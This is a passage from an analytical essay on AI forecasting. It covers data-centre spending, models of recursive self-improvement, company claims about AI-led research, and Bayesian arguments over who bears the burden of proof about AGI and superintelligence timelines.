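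Paying for this growth has become harder. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investments, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, also spent more than they took in, and Alphabet planned to raise $85 billion by issuing shares. The four companies lost $900 billion of market value in a single day after reporting their results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Investors still believed in AI, since cloud sales were growing very fast, but they had begun to question the cost of that growth.

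Even so, a sudden stop in 2027 looks unlikely. Alphabet expects to spend significantly more that year and had already committed to $924 billion of future purchases, according to 聯合新聞網's *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026). Bank of America estimates that the largest cloud companies will spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That would be about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, which is extremely fast growth but already slower than this year's. Oracle, a smaller competitor, expects its capital spending to peak in its 2027 and 2028 financial years and fall in 2029.

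### A slowdown from 2027 or AGI by 2030

The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written essays on AI and computing power, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". One of his reasons is that much of the recent progress came from using reinforcement learning to train models to reason, which at first took only a small share of the computing used in training. If it took 1% as much computing as the rest of the training, multiplying it by 100 would only about double the total, but multiplying it by 100 again would make the total about 50 times larger. A company that has used up the first hundredfold increase can't expect the second to come as quickly.

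Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 is a serious possibility. He agreed with Ord that the inputs couldn't keep growing at their present pace, but expected the limits to take hold a little later, between about 2028 and 2032. He calculated that AI chips would use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028 if sales held steady, so a further tenfold increase would take 40%. He also thought the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could comfortably make five times as many AI chips as it did then, but that making 50 times as many would be a huge challenge.

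Todd concludes that either AI becomes good enough to take over much of AI research before the inputs run short, or progress slows considerably. He gives the two outcomes roughly equal chances, though he says his estimate varies between 30% and 80% depending on the day. On this view, a few more years without AGI should lower one's estimate of the chance that it arrives in the years after that, because the period of fastest growth in inputs would be over.

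So far, events have favoured Todd's near-term forecast. He extrapolated that AI would manage tasks of about 6 hours by the end of 2026, and METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February. He also worried that sales might never justify a $10 billion training run, and Anthropic alone now earns more than that in a quarter. The slowdown Ord expected from 2027 hasn't appeared in Epoch's index, but it is too early to count this against him. Physical limits are also becoming more visible. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

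How soon the limits matter depends partly on how fast methods improve. Researchers measure this as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a model of the same ability needs half as much computing to train. Recent estimates for language models differ widely. Cunningham and colleagues list an estimate that efficiency triples each year for the main stage of training, and two estimates for the whole process, of 3.5 and 10 times a year. Over ten years, efficiency would grow about 59,000 times at the lowest of these rates and 10 billion times at the highest. Both trends are too short to make such projections reliable.

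Better methods may also be a poor substitute for more computing. A study by Gundlach and co-authors found that efficiency had improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest training runs but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Many improvements may therefore help only when companies also build larger models. If so, a shortage of computing would also limit the gains from better methods. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they knew larger models were coming, and that they might find different ones if computing stopped growing.

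### When improvement feeds on itself

If AI systems could do the work of AI researchers, companies could add research effort by running more copies of a program. Better programs would also do better research, a process called recursive self-improvement. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

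Good's conclusion doesn't follow without a further assumption about how strong the feedback is. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, and hold the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power fixed. In a simplified version of Cunningham and colleagues' model, efficiency improves at the rate

dA/dt = k × Aᴱ

where k is a constant. The exponent E shows how strongly past progress speeds up new progress. If efficiency rises by 1%, the pace of improvement rises by about E%. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, k × Aᴱ⁻¹. This falls as A rises if E is below 1, stays the same if E is exactly 1, and rises if E is above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2¹⁻ᴱ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the next ones go as follows:

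| E | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long as the last | 75 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 0.71 times as long as the last | 3.3 years |

In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 3.4 years. No real process could do that, so E would have to fall at some point, but many doublings could happen first.

E is the sum of two effects. The first is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, which includes the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. The second is feedback through AI, in which better methods make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better methods. If the direct effect is 0.4, progress fades with feedback of 0.5 (E = 0.9) and accelerates with feedback of 0.7 (E = 1.1). AI could do a lot of useful research without causing an explosion, and even full automation wouldn't guarantee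 one if new ideas became hard enough to find.

The model leaves out a second loop, in which more capable AI brings in revenue that pays for more computing. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower, since companies have to sell products and build data centres before they can use the extra computing.

### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He is willing to assume, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. His objections concern the growth after that, so they count much more against superintelligence, as DeepMind defines it, than against AGI.

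He says such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and also points to the falling productivity of research. He compares research to fishing in a pond where nobody puts the fish back. The easy ones go first, and each later catch takes longer. He argues that replacing human researchers with machines doesn't help, because the remaining discoveries are hard to make, whoever does the research.

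A commenter on the forum post *Summary*, a digest of Thorstad's paper, replies that research effort can grow faster than the difficulty of research. Suppose each doubling of AI's ability makes the next doubling twice as hard but also gives companies four times as much effective research labour. The next doubling then takes half as long, even though ideas are getting harder to find. The reply is correct, and Cunningham and colleagues' model also allows for this. Bloom and his co-authors' findings give reason to expect a low direct effect of past discoveries on new ones. But they can't show how large E is once AI does the research, because they come from products such as chips and crops, which did not do the research that improved them.

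Thorstad next objects that a process can go no faster than its slowest part allows. If nine-tenths of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before, the process becomes only ten times faster. AI research could hit this limit if machines produced ideas faster than companies could run experiments to test them. More computing power would help, but it requires chips and power plants, which no program can build quickly. Researchers have tried to estimate how far extra labour can replace extra experiments, but Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

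He also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and denser circuits need more energy and produce more heat. These limits make endless growth impossible, but they don't show that growth must stop near the human level. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics permits far more efficient thinking machines than today's. The limits are a better reason to think progress could slow, because getting around them could take many years.

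Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing has brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess and Go, where researchers measure strength by Elo ratings. But Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so when the rating grows linearly, the odds grow exponentially. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure that showed exponential improvement. METR's time horizon has since become one, though its units are uneven. Neither measure shows whether intelligence itself grows linearly or exponentially, because there is no agreed unit for it.

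### The proportionality thesis

Chalmers's argument for an explosion relies on his proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. In the formula above, this means assuming that E never falls below 1. Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says a fairly small difference in their design abilities led to a huge difference in what they designed, since Turing helped to create the computer and the average person created nothing like it.

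Thorstad replies that one observation can't establish how a process will behave over many rounds of improvement. Turing also worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. And he was exceptional at designing machines, which is different from being exceptionally intelligent. Some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent and still unable to do what he did.

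This criticism is convincing, and Chalmers's own example of shrinking gains shows he knew that the thesis could fail. But an explosion doesn't require the thesis to hold forever. If E stayed above 1 for ten doublings and then dropped, efficiency would still be about a thousand times higher.

One commenter on *Summary* asks why growth would have to be sustained at all, if a few days of it could leave humans far behind. Someone defending the paper answers that accelerating growth that soon ends would resemble the rise in world population from 1800 to 2000, which was impressive but not a complete break with the past. Another commenter thinks an explosion needn't be so surprising, because long-run economic growth has tended to speed up as the economy got larger. That is a fair reason not to give acceleration a very low prior probability, but such patterns can end abruptly. Thorstad mentions a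 famous 1960 model in which world population would become infinite by 2026 if it kept following its accelerating trend.

### What AI companies report about their own research

Most of the evidence that AI already speeds up AI research comes from the companies that sell it. Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it. Anthropic also said it found no sustained twofold acceleration in progress.

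The two findings are compatible. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would be done only 1 / (1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. By the same arithmetic, automating 50% of the work would double the speed, and automating 90% would make it ten times as fast. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end of automation, so its absence now is only weak evidence that it won't come later. But the last tenth may be the hardest to automate, as it was for driverless cars.

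OpenAI said in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, a target it has a commercial interest in announcing. Anthropic has a similar interest. Mowshowitz reads its filing as saying that its core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

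Cunningham and colleagues collect several other company figures. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but lines of code are a poor measure of research. In one comparison of decisions about how to continue a research project, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That suggests its researchers find the models very useful, though the share could have started close to zero.

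People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR trial in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but the trial is still a good reason to be cautious about productivity surveys, including the one in which Anthropic's staff said Claude made them about four times as productive.

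### An estimate of the feedback's strength

Cunningham and colleagues, most of them economists at universities and research organisations, have tried to work out whether the feedback can already sustain itself. In their calculation, it can if

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of ln A > 1

The first factor compares growth in algorithmic efficiency with growth in research effort. Both are assumed to have tripled each year, so the factor is 1. The last factor is the 6.5 points on Epoch's index from earlier. The gain in research effort for each extra point must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

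They then estimate the actual gain. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If Anthropic's staff had become four times as productive by 2026, the gain per point would be ln 4 / 16, or about 9%. Even with this fourfold figure, which the researchers think is very likely too high, the gain falls well short of the 15% threshold. Reaching it would have required a nearly twelvefold rise in productivity over those 16 points.

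These numbers make the conclusion look more secure than it is. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate on their list, and research effort still triples, the first factor is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold figure would then be enough. With a twofold gain, the upper end of what technical workers reported in a METR survey, the result would be about 4% per point, which is still too low. Epoch's index also supports the researchers' conclusion. If the feedback were self-sustaining, the index should gain more points each year, but it has risen at a steady pace since late 2024.

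Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out that it will soon sustain itself. Forecasters disagree about how likely this is. In a 2025 METR survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster, someone with an excellent forecasting record, gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast is about a different event, since an AI system could build a successor without speeding up progress.

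An acceleration might also be limited to work that a computer can check. AI systems can try thousands of ways to make a training program run faster because they can measure each result immediately. Such feedback may help them much less in choosing which research question is worth a year's work. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than a broad one. Mathematics and programming would then advance very quickly while other abilities lagged behind, unless the narrow systems discovered a method, such as learning from far fewer examples, that improved those abilities too.

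## Who bears the burden of proof

Many people who doubt forecasts of superintelligence say that whoever makes the claim has to prove it, and they don't try to refute it themselves. In 2026, some people who expect AGI fairly soon began to say that the burden of proof is on the doubters. "Burden of proof" has three meanings, and people on both sides often switch between them without noticing.

### In court, in debate and in belief

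Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is poor, and the burden of proof determines who loses if it is inconclusive. A prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while the claimant in most civil cases only has to show that a claim is more likely true than false. Lawyers also distinguish the burden of producing enough evidence for a case to go ahead from the burden of persuading the court at the end. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) defines five burdens and four standards of proof precisely enough for a computer to apply them.

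In debate, whoever asserts something has to support it when challenged. The philosopher Douglas Walton saw this rule as a practical way to let a discussion end when neither side has conclusive evidence. The rule covers negative assertions too, so someone who says "superintelligence isn't coming" has to argue for that claim. Someone who says only "I'm not convinced that superintelligence is coming" doesn't have to argue for anything, because they have made no claim about AI.

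For beliefs, the burden of proof is the amount of evidence a claim needs before it is reasonable to accept it. The psychologists Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The burden of proof and its role in argumentation*, think that theories of argument have confused this with the burden of proof in court. Courts have to make practical decisions, but people in a discussion often want only to make a belief stronger or weaker, and it may not matter whether the belief passes a threshold such as reasonable doubt. If new evidence raises someone's estimate of the chance of AGI within ten years from 5% to 10%, that person has learned something important, even though the evidence would not meet a court's standard of proof.

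*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the law has long practical experience with these problems and is a useful model for everyday arguments, despite some differences. The legal model does seem useful when a discussion has to end in a decision. But forecasters disagree about how probable AGI is, and they can't work that out from legal rules.

People also confuse "nobody has proved it" with "it is false". Textbooks call this the argument from ignorance and treat it as a fallacy. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argue that some versions are legitimate and that the textbook examples are merely weak. The argument's strength depends on whether we would expect to have found proof if the claim were true. If you search a small flat for a dog and find none, there is probably no dog. But in 2012 nobody could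 have proved that machines would translate as well as they did in 2024. Similarly, even if AGI were ten years away, we probably couldn't prove it now, so the lack of proof is weak evidence against that forecast.

### What "extraordinary" means in numbers

In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford use probability theory to explain why some arguments are stronger than others of the same form. Bayes' rule also gives the burden of proof in belief an exact size. To raise a claim from its prior to some higher probability, the evidence needs a likelihood ratio of

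target odds / prior odds

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised a verbal version of this: "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Thorstad defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, so the slogan follows from the formula.

Suppose that the product gains of recent years are twice as likely if AGI is a decade away as if it isn't. The effect on people with different priors would be as follows:

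| Prior | After the product gains | Likelihood ratio needed for 50% | Likelihood ratio needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 999 | 8,991 |
| 1% | 2% | 99 | 891 |
| 10% | 18% | 9 | 81 |
| 50% | 67% | 1 | 9 |

If one person initially gives far greater AI capabilities a 1% chance and another gives them 10%, they can agree completely about the evidence and still end up at 2% and 18%. They will probably keep arguing about AI products, even though their disagreement is about the prior.

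Small pieces of evidence can add up if they are independent. Seven such pieces with a likelihood ratio of 2 each would raise the probability that AGI is near from 1% to 56%. Product releases aren't independent. Anyone who has seen ten upgrades expects an eleventh whether or not AGI is near, so the eleventh should barely change that probability.

Ordinary evidence can be strong enough to establish a very improbable claim. If a lottery has ten million tickets, the claim that a particular ticket won has a prior probability of one in ten million. Yet people rightly believe it when a newspaper reports the winning number. If the paper is wrong 1% of the time and any wrong number is as likely as any other, the chance that it prints this number by mistake is about one in a billion. The report is therefore nearly a billion times more likely if the ticket won than if it didn't, which raises the probability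 that it won to 99%. A newspaper that printed the same number every week would provide no evidence. Routine upgrades are closer to this second case, because companies would release them whether or not far greater AI capabilities were coming.

### Reasons for a low prior

Thorstad applies Sagan's standard to the hypothesis of a sustained intelligence explosion. He says it isn't enough to show that such growth is physically possible, that the evidence doesn't rule it out, or that a few considerations suggest it. To show how strong the claim is, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence first doubles after seven and a half months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after just under a year and a half, and becomes infinite a few days later. A quantity that doubled every two years would take 20 years to grow a thousandfold.

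A claim this specific should start with a low probability, but Thorstad doesn't say how low. He also lists the fact that the claim is extraordinary as a reason for doubt, separate from his objections about bottlenecks and the rising difficulty of research. If the claim is implausible because of those objections, they shouldn't be counted twice. Like his other objections, the low starting probability is mainly a reason to doubt superintelligence, not AGI.

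deBoer bases his doubts on human psychology. People in every age, he argues, have believed that theirs was the decisive one. His examples include religious expectations of a day of judgment, the Jacobins of the French Revolution, and a Xhosa girl whose prophecy persuaded her people to slaughter their cattle and so caused a famine. He thinks consciousness itself makes people feel that they live at a special time, and that many of them are unhappy with modern life and long for a break with it. In his view, the best bet anyone can make is that tomorrow will be more or less like today.

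This is a good reason to ignore excitement. If people announce a new era in every century, they would probably be announcing one now whether or not it was coming. But evidence that is equally likely either way leaves the probability of a new era unchanged, so the excitement is no reason to lower it.

A good bet about tomorrow can be a poor bet about the next few decades. Suppose some new technology transforms daily life once every 200 years on average. The chance of that happening tomorrow is about 1 in 73,000, but the chance of it happening within 30 years is 14%. deBoer himself mentions cars, electric light and the fall in deaths in childbirth as real transformations, all from the past two centuries. A fair prior has to be based on these as well as on the failed prophecies.

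deBoer asks believers in AI to show him the changes instead of predicting them. That is a reasonable thing to ask of anyone who says AI has already transformed the world. No forecast can meet this demand, however, including the one in deBoer's own long footnote, where he describes a future in which language models disappoint. (He calls it plausible, not certain.)

Karnofsky tried to quantify the suspicion that people overrate the importance of their own time. Humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. The prior probability that this century is the most important is then between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, but Karnofsky gives it a 15–30% chance.

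Karnofsky argues that the prior should be near the top of this range. If people are going to found a lasting galaxy-wide civilisation at some point in the next 1,000 centuries, the chance that it happens in any given century is about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15–30% takes a likelihood ratio of roughly 180 to 430, and he accepts that this leaves him with a burden of proof. As further evidence that the present is unusual, he notes that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history.

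The claim that transformative AI will arrive this century is weaker, though, because it could be true even if a later century mattered more. Karnofsky gives transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. Counting centuries therefore places a heavy burden of proof on the claim that this is the most important century, but a much lighter one on the claim about AI.

Karnofsky also distrusts any rule that would reliably lead people in the most important century to deny that they live in it. But a rule can mislead a few people and still be a good one. A lottery winner who assumes "I probably haven't won" is wrong, but finds out by checking the numbers. A low prior does no harm as long as ordinary evidence of the right type can overturn it.

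Some people base a low prior on the record of failed predictions about AI. A review that Karnofsky cites found that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts after that expected human-level AI in the medium term. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercially useful expert systems. The record up to 2021 therefore contains one large wave of failed AGI forecasts rather than an unbroken series. The review came from Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky helped to run, so it isn't an independent check on his view.

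### A prior from seventy years of trying

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy builds a prior from as little information as possible. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded AI as a field. Each year, this person learns only how much effort went into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

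The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow after seeing it rise N times, and answered (N + 1)/(N + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) explains that this amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. The rule gives absurd results for AGI. In 1956, it would have put the chance of achieving it at 50% in the first year and 91% within ten years.

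Davidson replaces the 50% with a more sensible first-year chance, f. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (1/f + n)

The chance of success at some point in the next k years is then

k / (1/f + n + k − 1)

Davidson's central value for f is 1/300. After 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026, the chance of AGI is 1/370 in the next year and 10/379, or 2.6%, in the next ten years. Lindy's law would give the same chances if the absence of AGI had already lasted 369 years.

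To choose f, Davidson looked at other projects. He listed 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, which took a median of 75 years. Since the list contains only successes, he allowed for failures and took a 25% chance of success within 100 years as a conservative estimate, which gives an f of 1/300. Well-known mathematical conjectures have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he considers them the least informative comparison. His preferred range runs from 1/1,000 to 1/100:

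| First-year chance (f) | Chance in the next year | Chance in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1/1,070 | 0.9% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 2.6% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 5.6% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1/72 | 12.3% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI lower the yearly chance of success only slightly, by less than a fifth if f is 1/300. People who put the ten-year chance far below 1% therefore can't justify that estimate by saying that researchers have been trying since 1956. They need some reason to think that, before anyone started, AGI already looked likely to take thousands of years.

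The calculation so far treats 1960 and 2026 as equal, although far more people work on AI now. Davidson therefore also counts attempts by research effort, with each 1% increase in the total effort to date as one attempt. He takes 4.3% a year as the normal growth of research effort and about 11% as the growth in AI. One year of AI research then counts for about 2.5 normal years, so the past 70 years count as 174 and the next ten as 25:

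25 / (300 + 174 + 25 − 1) = 5.0%

The past failures count for more too, but the larger number of future attempts outweighs them, and the chance nearly doubles.

Counting by computing power raises the estimate further. In 2021, Davidson's central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% when he counted years, 8% for research effort and 15% for computing power. His lower scenario for computing assumed the largest training run of 2036 would cost $100 million, but Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than that. Faster spending means more attempts sooner, but the attempts that have already failed to produce AGI lower the chance that later ones will succeed. Davidson combined the three methods, gave 10% weight to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

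Karnofsky uses these figures to argue that his forecast doesn't carry an enormous burden of proof. Moving from 8% to his "more than 10%" by 2036 requires evidence about AI with a likelihood ratio of only about 1.3. Moving from Davidson's 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50% requires a ratio of 6.7.

One commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post that introduced the report, points out that the same prior should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and accurate ten-year forecasting. Davidson uses a similar argument to limit f. If ten transformative technologies each had an f of 1/50, we would expect 1.7 of them to arrive in the first decade, which is far too many. An f of 1/300 lowers that to about 0.3.

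A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* calls the method useless because there is no such thing as a "first trial" for AGI. AI research is indeed not a series of yearly trials with a fixed chance of success, and the computers of 1957 were far too weak for AGI. Davidson admits that a constant chance is unrealistic, but he also built models in which researchers had to complete several steps first, and after a few decades these agreed with the simple model to within a factor of two. The method can still serve as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about how AI works, though the result depends heavily on which past projects one compares with AGI. Davidson also thought the method's near-term figures were too high because the systems of 2021 were nowhere near AGI, but that correction is harder to justify in 2026.

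### Whether economic history makes acceleration ordinary

The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for about 200 years. Karnofsky thinks that AI able to automate science could raise that rate to 100% or more, which would be extraordinary by comparison. But he points out that growth has mostly sped up over thousands of years. When one of his colleagues projected the whole record forward, growth became explosive between 2043 and 2065. On this view, acceleration is normal and the steady growth of the last two centuries may be a "blip".

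The longer record is less reliable than it appears. Nobody measured output in ancient times, and researchers disagree about whether the estimates show continuous acceleration or a few separate eras, each with faster growth than the one before. If there were only a few eras, there have been too few jumps in growth to predict when the next will come. The model behind the projection also does not easily account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

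Growth sped up in the past partly because richer societies had more people, who came up with more ideas. Richer societies now have fewer children. AI systems might take the place of the missing researchers and restart the process, but then the projection assumes the kind of AI it is supposed to make less surprising.

The slowdown since the 1960s also looks larger if one counts doublings of the economy instead of years. World output has doubled about three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6% to around 3%. Earlier in history, growth was usually faster after three doublings than before them. Karnofsky accepts that steady growth is a reason to be particularly sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. He uses the long record mainly to argue against dismissing acceleration outright. The record supports that argument, but it isn't strong enough to make acceleration the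 default expectation.

### Attempts to shift the burden

The philosopher Karl Popper emphasised that no number of white swans can prove that all swans are white, while a single black one disproves it. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, coined the word "vulgopopperianism" for the misuse of this idea. A vulgopopperian finds some asymmetry between two rival hypotheses and uses it to put the whole burden of proof on the one he dislikes. Until someone proves that one conclusively, he takes the other for granted.

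Häggström describes a seminar in Gothenburg where two colleagues, Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi, attacked the idea that superintelligence might arrive within a century. By his account, they treated superintelligence like the black swan. Building one would prove it possible, and until then they dismissed every argument for it as showing "mere logical possibility". Häggström imagines an opponent who does the reverse, which is equally arbitrary. This opponent says that if superintelligence is out of reach before 2100, there must be some provable obstacle, and that everyone should assume it is within reach until somebody finds that obstacle.

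Dubhashi later compared the worry about superintelligence to the fear that a particle accelerator would create a black hole and destroy the world. Häggström answered that physicists have published strong arguments that such an accident is improbable, but nobody has done the same for superintelligence. The physicists' arguments are specific to accelerators, so they don't show that the risk from superintelligence is low.

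Häggström wants people to treat the two hypotheses symmetrically. This is right as a rule about who has to give reasons, but it doesn't follow that both hypotheses start at 50%. Someone could demand equally good arguments from both sides and still start with Davidson's 20% probability of AGI by 2100, or with a lower probability for superintelligence.

The LessWrong post *Ordinary claims require ordinary evidence* tries to shift the burden of proof to those who think AI is safe. It derives the danger of AI from five "axioms", the first of which is that AI gets better and never worse, and concludes that the danger is the ordinary claim and safety the extreme one. A commenter replies that all rational people see their own conclusions as natural consequences of the evidence, so by this standard nobody would ever make an extraordinary claim. The commenter adds that "better, never worse" doesn't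 mean AI will improve forever or soon surpass humans. The argument from product gains has the same gap, because steady gains so far don't by themselves show that AI will become far more capable.

Schubert has a better case for shifting the burden. He writes for people who distrust long theoretical arguments and prefer clear trends. They had good reason to be wary of AGI forecasts in 2020. One of the best known, by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, compared the computing used to train AI with that of the human brain. Its median date was around 2052, but this shifted by decades depending on the biological process chosen for comparison. By 2026, there were direct trends in test results and revenue. Schubert argues that very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and that those who expect such a slowdown now bear the burden of proof.

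A sceptic who asked for trends can't fairly ignore them once given them. But Schubert and deBoer each present their own view as the cautious one. deBoer expects the world to stay roughly as it is, while Schubert expects it to keep changing at roughly the current rate. If AI revenue keeps tripling every year, these expectations will soon conflict, and calling one of them conservative doesn't make it more probable. Revenue growth must also slow sharply at some point, because no industry can outgrow the world economy for long. The dispute is about when, and the sceptic already has some evidence, since companies usually grow more slowly as they get larger.

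The commenter who compared AI companies to a sandwich chain also objects that investors can't pick shares by extending the last three years of a price graph. But share prices are unusual, because if this method worked, traders would buy at once and the pattern would disappear. Trends in sales or in the cost of solar panels don't disappear this way.

### Swapping the claims

A rule about the burden of proof should hold both sides to the same standard. "Progress will level off soon" and "progress will continue to superintelligence" are both claims about the future. If people who expect progress to continue have to explain what will drive it, people who expect a stall have to explain what will cause it and roughly when. If failed AGI forecasts count against the first group, sigmoid curves fitted too early count against the second.

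Refuting the claim that AI progress will soon stop doesn't establish that it will reach superintelligence, or vice versa, since progress could continue for ten years and then stop well short. Lindy's law gives a 22% chance that a trend dating from 2019 ends within two years, and Davidson's method gives about a 3–5% chance of AGI within ten years. Someone who used only these defaults would have to put the chance that neither happens at 73% or more.

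Confident sceptics also bear a burden of proof, and its size can be measured. Davidson puts the chance that AGI won't arrive by 2100 at 80%. To go from 80% to 99%, a sceptic needs evidence that is about 25 times as likely if AGI doesn't arrive by then as if it does. Pointing out that the other side hasn't proved its case doesn't provide that evidence.

### The burden of each conclusion

The claim that AGI is possible needs little further evidence, because brains show that a physical system can think at the human level. Popper's asymmetry, that one counterexample can refute a universal claim, therefore works against anyone who says that no machine could ever match a human. Superintelligence has no such example, so the case for it depends on the weaker argument that nobody has found a reason for a limit near the human level. Better products add almost nothing to either argument.

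Anyone who claims that AGI will probably come some day must also argue that people will keep trying for long enough and that the obstacles can be overcome. Davidson's formula can't support that argument because it assumes the result. For any f above zero, the chance of success approaches 100% if the attempts go on forever. With an f of 1/300, and counting each year as one attempt, it would take another 369 years to reach an even chance. Product gains lend some support to the claim that people will keep trying, because they give people a reason to keep paying for the research.

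Anyone who names a date has a much heavier burden of proof. Raising the chance of AGI within ten years from 2.6% to 50% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 37, or about 19 if the starting chance is 5%. For AGI within two years, counting by years gives a prior of only 0.5%, so an even chance requires a ratio of about 185. Altman said only that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. If "might" meant a 10% chance, the ratio would still have to be about 20 for AGI, and higher for superintelligence. Product gains with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the ten-year chance from 2.6% to about 5%. The remaining factor of 18 needed to reach 50% would have to come from other evidence that would be very surprising if AGI were far away, such as a system that learned one unfamiliar job after another without help from its developers.

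## Whether the burden shifts when a decision must be made

Putting the chance of AGI within ten years at 50% takes strong evidence, but people often act on much smaller chances, as when they insure houses they don't expect to burn down. How much evidence a person needs before acting depends on how probable the danger is, the drawbacks of acting, and what could happen otherwise.

### A short argument for precaution

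One argument for AI safety, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, needs only a 1% chance. It has four premises:

1. Superintelligence is a matter of time, since nothing rules it out in principle and nobody should count on politics or society to prevent it.
2. Nobody can be confident that it is more than a decade away. Reasonable uncertainty leaves at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years.
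3. Nobody can be confident that humanity would survive it.
4. People shouldn't neglect a credible near-term risk of extinction or of losing control over their future, and a 1% chance of building such a technology within a decade counts as one.

The argument's conclusion is that the risk warrants urgent research and investment in precautions. Its 1% is only the chance that superintelligence is built. If superintelligence led to disaster one time in ten, the chance of disaster would be 0.1%.

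An AI researcher objected in the comments that the chance of superintelligence arriving in any particular decade is far below 1%. Language models can't identify the skills they lack and learn them efficiently, so in the researcher's view their progress isn't progress towards superintelligence and doesn't raise the estimate. This prior is lower than Davidson's 1–6% per decade for AGI. Superintelligence is a harder target, so a figure under 1% isn't absurd, but the researcher gave no calculation for it.

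The argument's author replied that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress, when some experts think it may be close, than in other decades. The present would surely be on a list, made in hindsight, of the 100 greatest periods of breakthroughs in computer science before superintelligence. If each period on the list is equally likely to be the last, there is a 1% chance that the present one is. A sceptic can answer that the field is about 80 years old, so the present is probably nearer the start of the list than the end.

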